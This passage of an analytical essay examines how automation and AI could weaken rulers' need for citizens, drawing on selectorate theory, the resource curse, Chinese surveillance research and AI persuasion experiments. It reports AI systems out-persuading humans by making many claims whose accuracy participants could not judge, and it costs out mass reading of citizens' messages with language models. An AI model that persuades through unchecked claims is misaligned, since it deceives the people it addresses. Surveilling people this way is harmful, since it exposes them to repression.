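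Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. As king of Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he supported public works, laws to protect women and children, and votes for all men. As owner of the Congo Free State he depended on the Force Publique, which had fewer than 20,000 men and 400 European officers in a country of tens of millions. His agents forced the Congolese to gather rubber and beat, maimed or killed those who fell short. As many as 10 million people may have died. The comparison holds the ruler constant, but racism and distance also separated the two countries, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the size of the coalition he depended on.

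Under the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952, income per person grew by an average of 3.04 per cent a year, against 1.78 per cent under the 179 most autocratic. At those rates, an income of $500 would reach about $2,200 after fifty years in the democracy and $1,200 in the autocracy. (The article gives $4,480 for the democracy, double what its growth rate yields.) Good government did not help autocrats keep their jobs. A leader with a small coalition and a flourishing black market had a 10 per cent chance of lasting 19 years, but one who delivered peace and fast growth had the same chance of lasting only 13.5. Among leaders with large coalitions, good performance raised the time they had a 10 per cent chance of lasting from 8 years to 12.5.

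Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call their measures crude. Their index for W, the size of the winning coalition, has only five values and correlates at 0.83 with a standard democracy score. This correlation makes it hard to separate the effect of needing many supporters from the effects of courts, a free press and fair elections, though the theory treats these largely as results of a large coalition. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023), later work using the same theory, found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, but that coalition size matters more.

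There is also a theoretical objection. Arena and Nicoletti show that the link between a large coalition and public goods depends on a few odd modelling choices. Without them, a leader with a large coalition may prefer "club goods", which benefit a group, such as one party's voters, and exclude everyone else. This seriously weakens the claim that democracies serve the whole public. It weakens the argument about automation less, because that argument requires only that rulers neglect people whose support they don't need.

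### A worked example

A University of Chicago lecture, *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), sets out a simple numerical version of the theory. In it, a country has 1,000 people, all of them in the selectorate. The ruler has a budget of 2,000 and keeps whatever he doesn't spend. A water system would cost 300 but be worth 1 to each person, or 1,000 in total. A challenger offers to spend the whole budget, but he can't promise anyone in particular a place in his coalition.

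Before automation, the ruler needs 400 supporters. The challenger would build the water system and divide the remaining 1,700 among 400 supporters of his own, giving each 4.25. A supporter who deserts the ruler has a 400 in 1,000 chance of being one of them, so she can expect 1.7 in money plus 1 from the water, or 2.7. The ruler has to match that for each of his 400 supporters. Paying them entirely in money would cost 1,080. Building the water system and paying each supporter 1.7 costs 980, so he builds it and keeps 1,020.

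Now suppose machines replace most soldiers and officials, and the ruler needs only 50 supporters. The challenger also needs only 50 and could pay each of them 34, but a deserter's chance of joining them is now 1 in 20. She can still expect 2.7. Matching this would cost the ruler 385 with the water system and 135 without it, so he shuts the water off and keeps 1,865. His 50 supporters are as well off as before, and the other 950 people lose the only thing the government gave them.

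The ruler has a budget R and supplies the public good only when its price, p, is less than W. When p is less than S, he spends W(R − p)/S plus the smaller of p and W. The table adds two variations.

| Situation | W | S | Price of water | Water supplied? | Value to each supporter | Value to everyone else | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 400 | 1,000 | 300 | Yes | 2.7 | 1 | 1,020 |
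| Machines replace most supporters | 50 | 1,000 | 300 | No | 2.7 | 0 | 1,865 |
| Only 100 people have useful skills | 50 | 100 | 300 | No | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Machines also make water cheap | 50 | 1,000 | 40 | Yes | 2.96 | 1 | 1,862 |

A bigger budget wouldn't bring the water back, because even if automation raised the ruler's income tenfold, the price would still be 300 and the coalition still 50. A lower price would, as the last row shows. It therefore matters whether AI lowers the cost of medicine, housing and schooling as well as making the state rich.

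The model makes the harsh assumptions that the ruler cares only about the money he keeps and that the water has no effect on what people produce. A real ruler with an income of 20,000 and a little goodwill might well spend 300 on water. In most countries, the water would also affect how much people produce, so a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy.

### The resource curse

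Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add taxpayers and the threat of revolution to the theory. Public goods partly pay for themselves, because healthy, informed people produce more and so pay more tax. But some public goods, such as a free press and the right to assemble, also help people organise against the government. A ruler who fears a revolt can placate people with more public goods or take these freedoms away to stop them from organising. Taking them away costs a government much less if its money comes from oil or foreign aid, because it loses little revenue when its people produce less. In the paper's statistical tests, governments with such income responded to the threat of revolt by cutting public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while governments without it provided more public goods and became more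 democratic.

The resource curse is the tendency of people in countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and less free than their country's wealth would suggest. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, was the first to test the political half of this claim statistically across many countries. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for income and other factors. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. The effect of oil was not confined to the Middle East, and he found a similar effect for minerals but not for crops.

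The main problem is how Ross measured oil wealth. He divided a country's oil exports by the size of its economy, a choice he regretted in *A Closer Look* (2006). That paper was about civil war, which can destroy a country's factories but leave its oil wells, making the country look dependent on oil because of the war. A dictator who ruined every industry except oil would distort the democracy figures in the same way. The 2001 result also weakens when researchers use statistical estimates to fill gaps in countries' records.

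In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil does, because the two countries differed in many ways before either found any. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it came to rely on oil or minerals. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests the countries became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil does make countries less democratic, but only after about 1980, once governments had taken over the oil fields from foreign companies and could keep the profits. Other researchers have found that this result is not robust either. Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article that disputes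 that oil has made Russia less democratic.

Nobody can be confident that oil makes the average country less democratic. Its effect may depend on who is in charge when the country finds it. Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, it already had an honest civil service, working courts, an active press and more than sixty years of stable democracy. It put the profits into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

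Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, but weaker evidence that they can survive when the state no longer needs its people. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, and most of the rest still depends on Norwegians who work, run businesses and buy things.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect governments and companies that can use AI to do their work to lose their incentive to invest in people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. A government educates children partly because they will grow up to pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, educating children would add almost nothing to government revenue. People sometimes object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that even if parents do, no one with money would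 have a reason to pay for the schools.

They think this curse would be stronger than the oil curse, for two reasons. An oil state still needs people for its army and government offices, whereas AI and robots could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do while also changing how it treats women.

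Drago and Laine treat a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies as a warning sign. In 2022 that share was 11.5 per cent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They expect it to rise towards the levels of oil states such as Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. But the share can also be high in a healthy democracy such as Ireland, which got about 27 per cent of its tax revenue from companies in 2023, much of it from a few foreign multinationals. A better warning sign would be a fall in how much a government loses when its people stop working.

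Rulers with the same incentive can behave very differently, as they did in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, think that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced one when he came to power in 1970, during a communist-backed rebellion.

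This suggests that the ability to rebel can protect people even when the state doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on it under advanced AI. The ruler would still gain by neglecting people, so he might return to repression once the danger had passed. Better surveillance could find rebels before they organised. And cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed rising. Oman's welfare state outlived the rebellion by decades, which weakens the first reason. The other two depend on how well the technology works and whether rebels can get it too.

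### Did democracy spread because rulers needed people?

Automation is a serious threat to people's rights if rulers granted those rights mainly because they needed soldiers and workers, but it may not be if rulers had other reasons.

Drago and Laine find support for the first view in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. In a modern example, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918, after four years of mass war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

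But many states have needed mass armies without granting much in return. The Assyrians gave iron weapons to huge armies and were still ruled by kings. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814, yet until 1918 it gave rich men's votes more weight in elections to the Prussian parliament. Other countries widened the vote without needing soldiers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Japan did so in December 1945, under American occupation and just after its army had disbanded.

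The need for workers has had equally mixed results, because being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse, leave or organise. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. In England wages rose and serfdom declined. In much of eastern Europe landlords eventually tightened serfdom instead, because they could stop peasants from leaving. Leopold also badly needed Congolese labour, and he got it by force. Today nearly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, and they have no vote even though the country could not do without their work.

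Scholars have several other explanations for the spread of democracy. Seymour Martin Lipset thought that economic growth created a middle class that demanded a say in politics. Barrington Moore thought it mattered whether commercial farming had drawn peasants into the modern economy. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich extend the vote when they fear revolution. Promising to spend more would not satisfy the poor, because the rich could break that promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote makes the promise harder to break. Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) and concluded that the poor mostly won it by threatening unrest, while women mostly gained it because parties wanted more voters.

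Przeworski's account, in which poor men got the vote because rulers feared unrest, fits the history better than the claim that governments gave them the vote in exchange for military service and labor. But it offers only limited comfort. Unrest threatens rulers because strikers can stop production and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automation would weaken both threats. Women's suffrage is more encouraging because it shows that people with political power may share it for reasons of their own, though the parties that competed for women's votes were already competing in real elections.

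### The people an automated state would still need

An automated state would still need engineers, technicians and suppliers to make the chips, repair the drones and notice when the software goes wrong. Drago and Laine accept that people may keep doing physical work for some time while robots catch up. A ruler who depended on all these people might seem unable to neglect the public.

That doesn't follow, because the people he depended on might be few. In the table's third row, only 100 people have skills that a ruler or his rival can use. The 50 the ruler employs become very hard to replace, so he has to pay them more than seven times as much as before. Everyone else still gets nothing. Equatorial Guinea has long relied on foreign companies and their engineers to extract its offshore oil, and the companies have not made the president share the money with the public.

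The insiders a ruler depends on can remove him without doing anyone else much good. In AD 193 the praetorian guards, whom Hume mentions, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. An engineer who could switch off an automated army would have the same kind of power. A ruler would have to worry that she might use it for the public, but he could choose engineers who shared his interests.

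Foreign suppliers and allies may do more, because some of them answer to voters. Outsiders noticed that ships brought vast riches out of the Congo and took back little except weapons, and they worked out that Leopold was using slave labour. He gave up the Congo in 1908, but he handed it to the Belgian state, and the Congolese did not gain independence until 1960. A modern ruler without his own chip industry would be vulnerable to similar pressure, but governments usually apply it for their own purposes. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to protect its own security rather than to bring democracy to China.

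The number of essential people also matters more than the share of jobs that machines can do. In the worked example, the ruler keeps supplying water until his coalition falls below 300 people, then stops at once. A real government supplies many services at different costs, so as its coalition shrank, it would more likely cut them one at a time, starting with the most expensive. People might keep street lighting long after losing good hospitals.

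### Whether rights can outlive leverage

Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, children and people too disabled to work, though these groups don't fight and pay little tax on wages. This is a problem for the argument that rulers look after people because they need them.

States treat many people who do not work well partly because these people have other kinds of leverage. Pensioners vote, and in the United States they vote at higher rates than the young. Children will become workers. Nearly everyone expects to grow old and has a parent or child who needs care, so workers and taxpayers insist on decent treatment for people who are neither. If machines did all the work, those workers and taxpayers would lose their own leverage too. Leverage is least able to explain the treatment of people with severe intellectual disabilities, many of whom never work or vote. Over the past sixty years,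 rich countries have closed many of the institutions that confined them and given them new legal rights. Their families campaigned for these changes, but the state's needs do not easily explain them. Drago and Laine themselves list moral change since the Enlightenment, alongside wealth and incentives, as a possible reason why states came to treat people better.

People have also kept rights after losing one source of leverage. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because 18-year-olds could be drafted. It ended the draft in 1973, and they kept the vote. But the government still needed them as army volunteers, workers and taxpayers. There is no example yet of what happens to rights when people lose every source of leverage at once.

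Britain's hereditary lords are a closer match, because they lost most of what had made them powerful. Falling farm prices cut the value of their land from the 1870s, and industry created richer men. They could still block laws until 1911, and most kept their seats in Parliament until 1999, long after their real power had faded. A public that lost its leverage might likewise keep its vote for a long time, but find that the vote decided less and less.

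Hume thought that people become attached to any long-established system of government. A government can last for ages, he wrote, even if a group with no share in power owns much of the property, because the attached public would resist that group's attempts to take over. This is a reason to think that an established democracy could survive a great shift in wealth towards the owners of AI. But Hume thought that a wealthy group with even a small share in power can gradually extend its authority to match its wealth, as the House of Commons had done in England. Owners of AI who can vote, lobby and finance campaigns already have some share in power.

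## What surveillance, censorship and persuasion technology does for rulers

If only opinion keeps rulers in power, as Hume thought, they need to know what people think of them and may want to change it. They can look for their opponents, control what everyone says and reads, or persuade people to support them. Each used to take thousands of helpers. AI makes all three cheaper, but the evidence that it works is much stronger for some than for others.

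### Finding opponents

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. The usual estimate is that it also had 189,000 informers, or one for every 87 of the country's 16.4 million people. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk thinks there were nearer 110,000, or one for every 150. Even with this many people, the Stasi could read only a sample of what East Germans wrote. By common estimates, some 2,200 of its staff opened 90,000 letters a day, about 40 each.

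A small language model could read a day's worth of those letters for a few dollars. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and three words come to about four tokens. In late 2025, Google charged 10 cents per million tokens of text read by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and Anthropic charged $5 for its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5. If each letter had 300 words, reading a day's post would cost $3.60 with the Google model and $180 with the Anthropic one.

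Someone who sends and receives 100 text messages a day, averaging 15 words each, produces about 730,000 tokens a year. Reading them all would cost 7 cents with the small model and $3.65 with the large one. For all of East Germany, the yearly bill would be $1.2 million or $60 million, plus the cost of the model's written reports. Paying 91,000 staff even $10,000 a year each would cost $910 million.

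The government would still need access to the messages, which encryption makes difficult, and it would have to deal with the software's mistakes. Suppose one East German in a thousand seriously opposed the regime, and the software caught 90 per cent of them but also flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 14,800 opponents and 164,000 other people. Telling them apart would take many officers, though a brutal government might detain them all.

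Better information could also change how a ruler treats everyone else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the fact that people who fear arrest hide their views, so a dictator can't tell the few radicals who might organise a revolt from the many moderates who might join it. He spends money on things that benefit everybody, such as welfare, to keep the moderates from joining. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than pleasing the whole population. Knowing whom to arrest could therefore give the ruler in the earlier worked example a second reason to shut off the water, besides needing fewer supporters.

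Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so he compared how each county changed after completing its system with how other counties changed over the same period. Local governments with the system spent more on public security, spent less on welfare, farming and other public goods, and held more political prisoners. A similar pattern could also arise if restless counties received the system early, but the results held when Xu compared counties with similar histories. His theory applies to stable dictatorships that don't rely on oil or similar income.

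The best evidence on AI itself comes from *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI. In one contract, a city police department ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

They first asked whether unrest led officials to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), its security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had increased little before the unrest, so officials were probably reacting to it.

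It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison might suggest that AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which officials can't control. They used a statistical procedure to identify the local weather conditions that went with unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more AI, protest-friendly weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had bought more AI and more cameras together, the effect fell by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result doesn't just reflect well-run or modern local governments.

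This evidence is good but not overwhelming. In its simplest form, the result for AI alone just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it passes with a full set of controls. In quarters with average weather, places with more AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because officials bought both where trouble was growing. The data also count only events that reached the news, so they can't show whether people were less angry or just more afraid. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

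They also found that a year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. Repression also helped companies pay for better AI. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a restless area, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and many of them were for ordinary commercial customers.

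Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. The importing countries' institutions also tended to decline around the time of the imports, though this doesn't show that the technology caused the decline.

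China's surveillance system still relies on people, for example to visit someone a camera has identified. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations.

### The same tools in democracies

Democratic governments use similar technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, following each from the original idea through purchase, testing and use to its current state. It draws on investigative journalism, audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and similar sources.

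| System | Country and purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States: cameras that read number plates, in over 6,000 cities | Police gave vague reasons for searches; informal sharing let federal agencies get round state laws |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom: finding suspects in public places | Officers had wide discretion, and no dedicated law limited them |
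| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands: detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel: choosing military targets in Gaza | It had a 10 per cent error rate, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China: policing Xinjiang | It combined medical, travel and phone data on Uyghurs, and crude rules decided whom to detain |
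| Sfera | Russia: paying by face on the Moscow metro | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues found no sharp difference between types of regime in the features that help repression, although they had expected one. Private ownership did not protect people either. Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, and having so many owners makes it hard to say who is responsible for a misuse or to shut the network down.

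The comparison can't show that democracies are as dangerous as autocracies. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left the features that prevent it for later work. They also chose well-documented systems, which are more likely to be controversial. Israel is a doubtful example of a democracy using technology against its own voters, because Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections. Amsterdam was the only government in the comparison that formally dismantled its system, after audits found bias. That is only one case, but Moscow's metro passengers had no comparable way to get rid of Sfera.

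### Controlling what people say and read

Like the Stasi's letter-openers, censors used to have to read everything themselves. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that a single Chinese website might employ up to 1,000 censors, and that the government had between 20,000 and 50,000 internet police and monitors. The researchers downloaded social media posts before the censors reached them and later found that about 13 per cent had disappeared. The censors left much harsh criticism alone and concentrated on posts that might bring people onto the streets, even when those posts supported the government.

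Lists of banned words are cheaper than human readers but easy to evade. When Chinese censors blocked the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, 4 June, people wrote "May 35th" instead. A language model can often work out what such a phrase means from context, and can do so for every post at the prices above.

AI also gives censors fewer places to control. A web search returns many sites, each of which the government has to block or threaten, whereas a chatbot gives one answer. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025, reporters found that it would not discuss Tiananmen.

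How much censorship changes people's views depends partly on whether they want to know what it hides. In an experiment with about 1,800 people, published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the censors. Nearly half of those who received the tools never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news. But when the researchers also paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes about foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards. They became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. A censor can therefore achieve a lot by making information slightly inconvenient to get, as long as nobody gives people a reason to look for it.

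Sudden censorship can give people that reason. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users got software to evade the block, which led them to Facebook, Twitter and other sites the government had banned long before.

Censorship also protects surveillance from public anger. Many Chinese people tell pollsters they support the social credit system, a set of schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, think this is partly because most people never see the few whom surveillance helps to repress, and because censors hide the repression. In their experiment with 750 students, support fell among those told how the system could be used for repression. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, based on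 another survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, reports a similar loss of support, which was greatest when people thought the government was targeting them personally.

These experiments measured opinions about surveillance. Whether people who disliked it would do anything about it is another matter, especially if it worked.

### Changing what people believe

A human persuader can talk to only a few people a day, a limit AI doesn't share. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), AI also doesn't tire or lose patience, has no reputation to protect, and can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. Until recently, nobody knew whether AI could be more persuasive than a skilled person in a single conversation.

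*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities ran the experiments, and the preprint first appeared in June 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed messages to a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

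Compared with the control group, AI raised agreement by an average of about 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, and professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, raised it by 6.9. People who had done best in a persuasion tournament raised it by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, received about eight hours' pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two long coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7.

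AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect, and whether the claims were true made surprisingly little difference. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

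In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had once collected for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Because participants were giving away their own money, it is hard to dismiss the other results as people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

But the effects mostly wore off. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

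This is one reason why results in an experiment don't translate directly into political power. Another is that the participants were paid for their attention. Most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, and those who did would also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign contact barely affects how people vote in American general elections, which is a further reason for caution.

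The obstacles may be smaller under a dictator. Each person in the experiments heard one persuader and no rebuttal, which is closer to life under censorship than to a contested election. A government could also repeat the message every month through a chatbot that people already used for work or companionship. Nobody has tested what years of such conversations would do.

Knowing more about each person might improve persuasion less than people expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI messages tailored to someone's personality were significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains in 2025.

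Evidence from Nazi Germany suggests that even a monopoly on persuasion has limits. Maja Adena and colleagues compared German districts with better and worse radio reception in the 1930s. Once the Nazis controlled the radio, radio increased support for them overall, but their antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism was already common and backfired where it had historically been weak. A chatbot could adapt its message in a way that radio could not, so this limit may be weaker in future.

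Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a rich campaign might buy AI that is better at persuasion than its rivals' AI. Even if everybody had the same AI, the company that made it could decide which positions it would argue for. But they also note that cheap AI persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners who can't afford professionals.

### Spin dictators

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman think most dictators had moved from terror to manipulation before this AI existed. In "Informational Autocrats" (2019) and their book *Spin Dictators* (2022), they argue that such a ruler survives by convincing the public that he is competent. He holds elections and lets a few critical newspapers publish, but bribes or silences the better-informed people who could expose him. He uses as little visible violence as he can, because it would suggest that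 he was failing.

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman classified autocrats since 1946 by political killings, political prisoners, elections and press criticism. Spin dictators, who rule mainly by manipulating information, made up 13 per cent of the autocrats who took power in the 1970s and 53 per cent of those who did so in the 2000s. The share who ruled mainly by fear fell from 60 per cent to under 10. Autocrats' speeches also came to include less talk of violence and more of economic performance. In opinion polls from countries under spin dictators, educated people rated the government lower than others did, as one would expect if less informed people are easier to fool.

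Before AI, Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru paid large bribes to control television coverage. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records and videotapes of the bribes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied them and found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician. But Montesinos had not bribed one small cable channel, and in September 2000 it broadcast a tape of him bribing a congressman. By the end of November, Fujimori had fled to Japan and resigned.

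The theory has several problems. The figures count rulers rather than the people they rule, so China, which Guriev and Treisman class as a dictatorship of fear, counts no more than Singapore. Rulers may also use little violence because past violence still frightens people. And spin dictators can return to ruling through fear. Vladimir Putin was one of the main examples of a spin dictator, but after invading Ukraine in 2022 his government closed the remaining independent media and imprisoned people for criticising the war.

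Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright also found in 2020 that dictatorships which increased digital repression tended to increase torture and killing. This is some evidence against the idea that rulers control information instead of using force. Surveillance may help them do both, since it lets them arrest a few hundred organisers while the government seems fairly mild to everybody else.

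### Protests that succeeded and rulers who were misinformed

Surveillance did not keep East Germany's rulers in power. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi, the secret police, knew the protest was coming, and thousands of police and soldiers were waiting, but their commanders did not order an attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Chinese protesters won a smaller victory in late 2022. A fire in the city of Ürümqi that November killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading quickly and the economy was suffering. The police traced some of the protesters through their phones and detained them.

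Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh spent years buying equipment to monitor phones and the internet. When students protested in July 2024, it cut off the internet. The United Nations human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died in the crackdown. The army then refused to enforce a curfew by firing on crowds, and Hasina fled the country on 5 August.

In Leipzig and Dhaka, the rulers fell because the people with guns did not use them, rather than because surveillance failed to find the protesters. So these cases are weak evidence about a state with automated police or soldiers.

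Digital technology also helps people organise. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests of 2011. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in a city's VK users raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) built a mathematical model in which technology helps both protesters and the governments that try to stop them in advance. They concluded that it may still strengthen authoritarian rule overall. The model shows how this could happen, but the effect in a particular country depends on which side gains more.

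Rulers who frighten people also risk being misled by them. In 1958, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. Relying on these reports, it took grain from the countryside, and tens of millions of people starved. China's leaders have often let journalists report protests that reflect badly on local officials, partly to avoid being misled.

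Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang argued in 2023 that repression spoils the data AI depends on, because frightened people don't write down what they think. A model trained on censored text might give a dictator an equally censored picture of his country. He could keep an uncensored model for himself, but it would still have trouble detecting opinions that nobody had expressed.

### Amodei's warning

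Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks future systems will overcome most of these limits. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026), he argues that today's autocrats can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and many people will refuse some orders. He argues that systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would remove that limit.

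He fears four uses of such AI. Millions or even billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could break into computers, read all the world's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Personal AI agents with years of knowledge about their users could, he thinks, essentially brainwash many or most people. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy, like a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman.

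Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that worry him, because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, because the tools need so few operators that governments might get round their own safeguards. Autocracies that host large data centres but do not develop leading models come third, because they could seize the data centres. AI companies come last, though he admits this is awkward for him to say. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but could use their products to influence enormous numbers of customers.

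He would have democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers two uses always illegitimate: mass surveillance of a country's own people, which Americans have since argued over, and mass propaganda. He notes that existing law might allow the US government to record every conversation in public places, and that AI could now turn those recordings into a record of each person's loyalties. He is less strict about autonomous weapons and strategic advice, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. He wants close oversight of these, possibly from outside the executive branch, so that a handful of people can't command a drone army alone. He would also ban sales of advanced chips to China and treat the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

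Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies were a better reason to read the essay than its warnings. Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these remedies, since it sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese companies. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims independently, though it doesn't make them wrong.

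Amodei's claim about surveillance is well supported on cost, and the Chinese research suggests that even fairly simple AI helps suppress unrest. His claim about the limits of human cruelty is only partly right. The events in Leipzig and Dhaka support it, but the Khmer Rouge found enough willing killers without computers. His claim about brainwashing goes furthest beyond the evidence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people by about 13 points on average, and most of that effect disappeared within a year. Amodei is writing about much stronger systems that people would live with for years, so the experiments don't refute him, but they give little reason to think that most people could be made to believe whatever they are told.

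Amodei also argues that defences such as better drones might stop drone attacks, but only if the defender has AI as powerful as the attacker's. Even if power were balanced between countries, each government might still be free to repress its own people, who would not have such AI.

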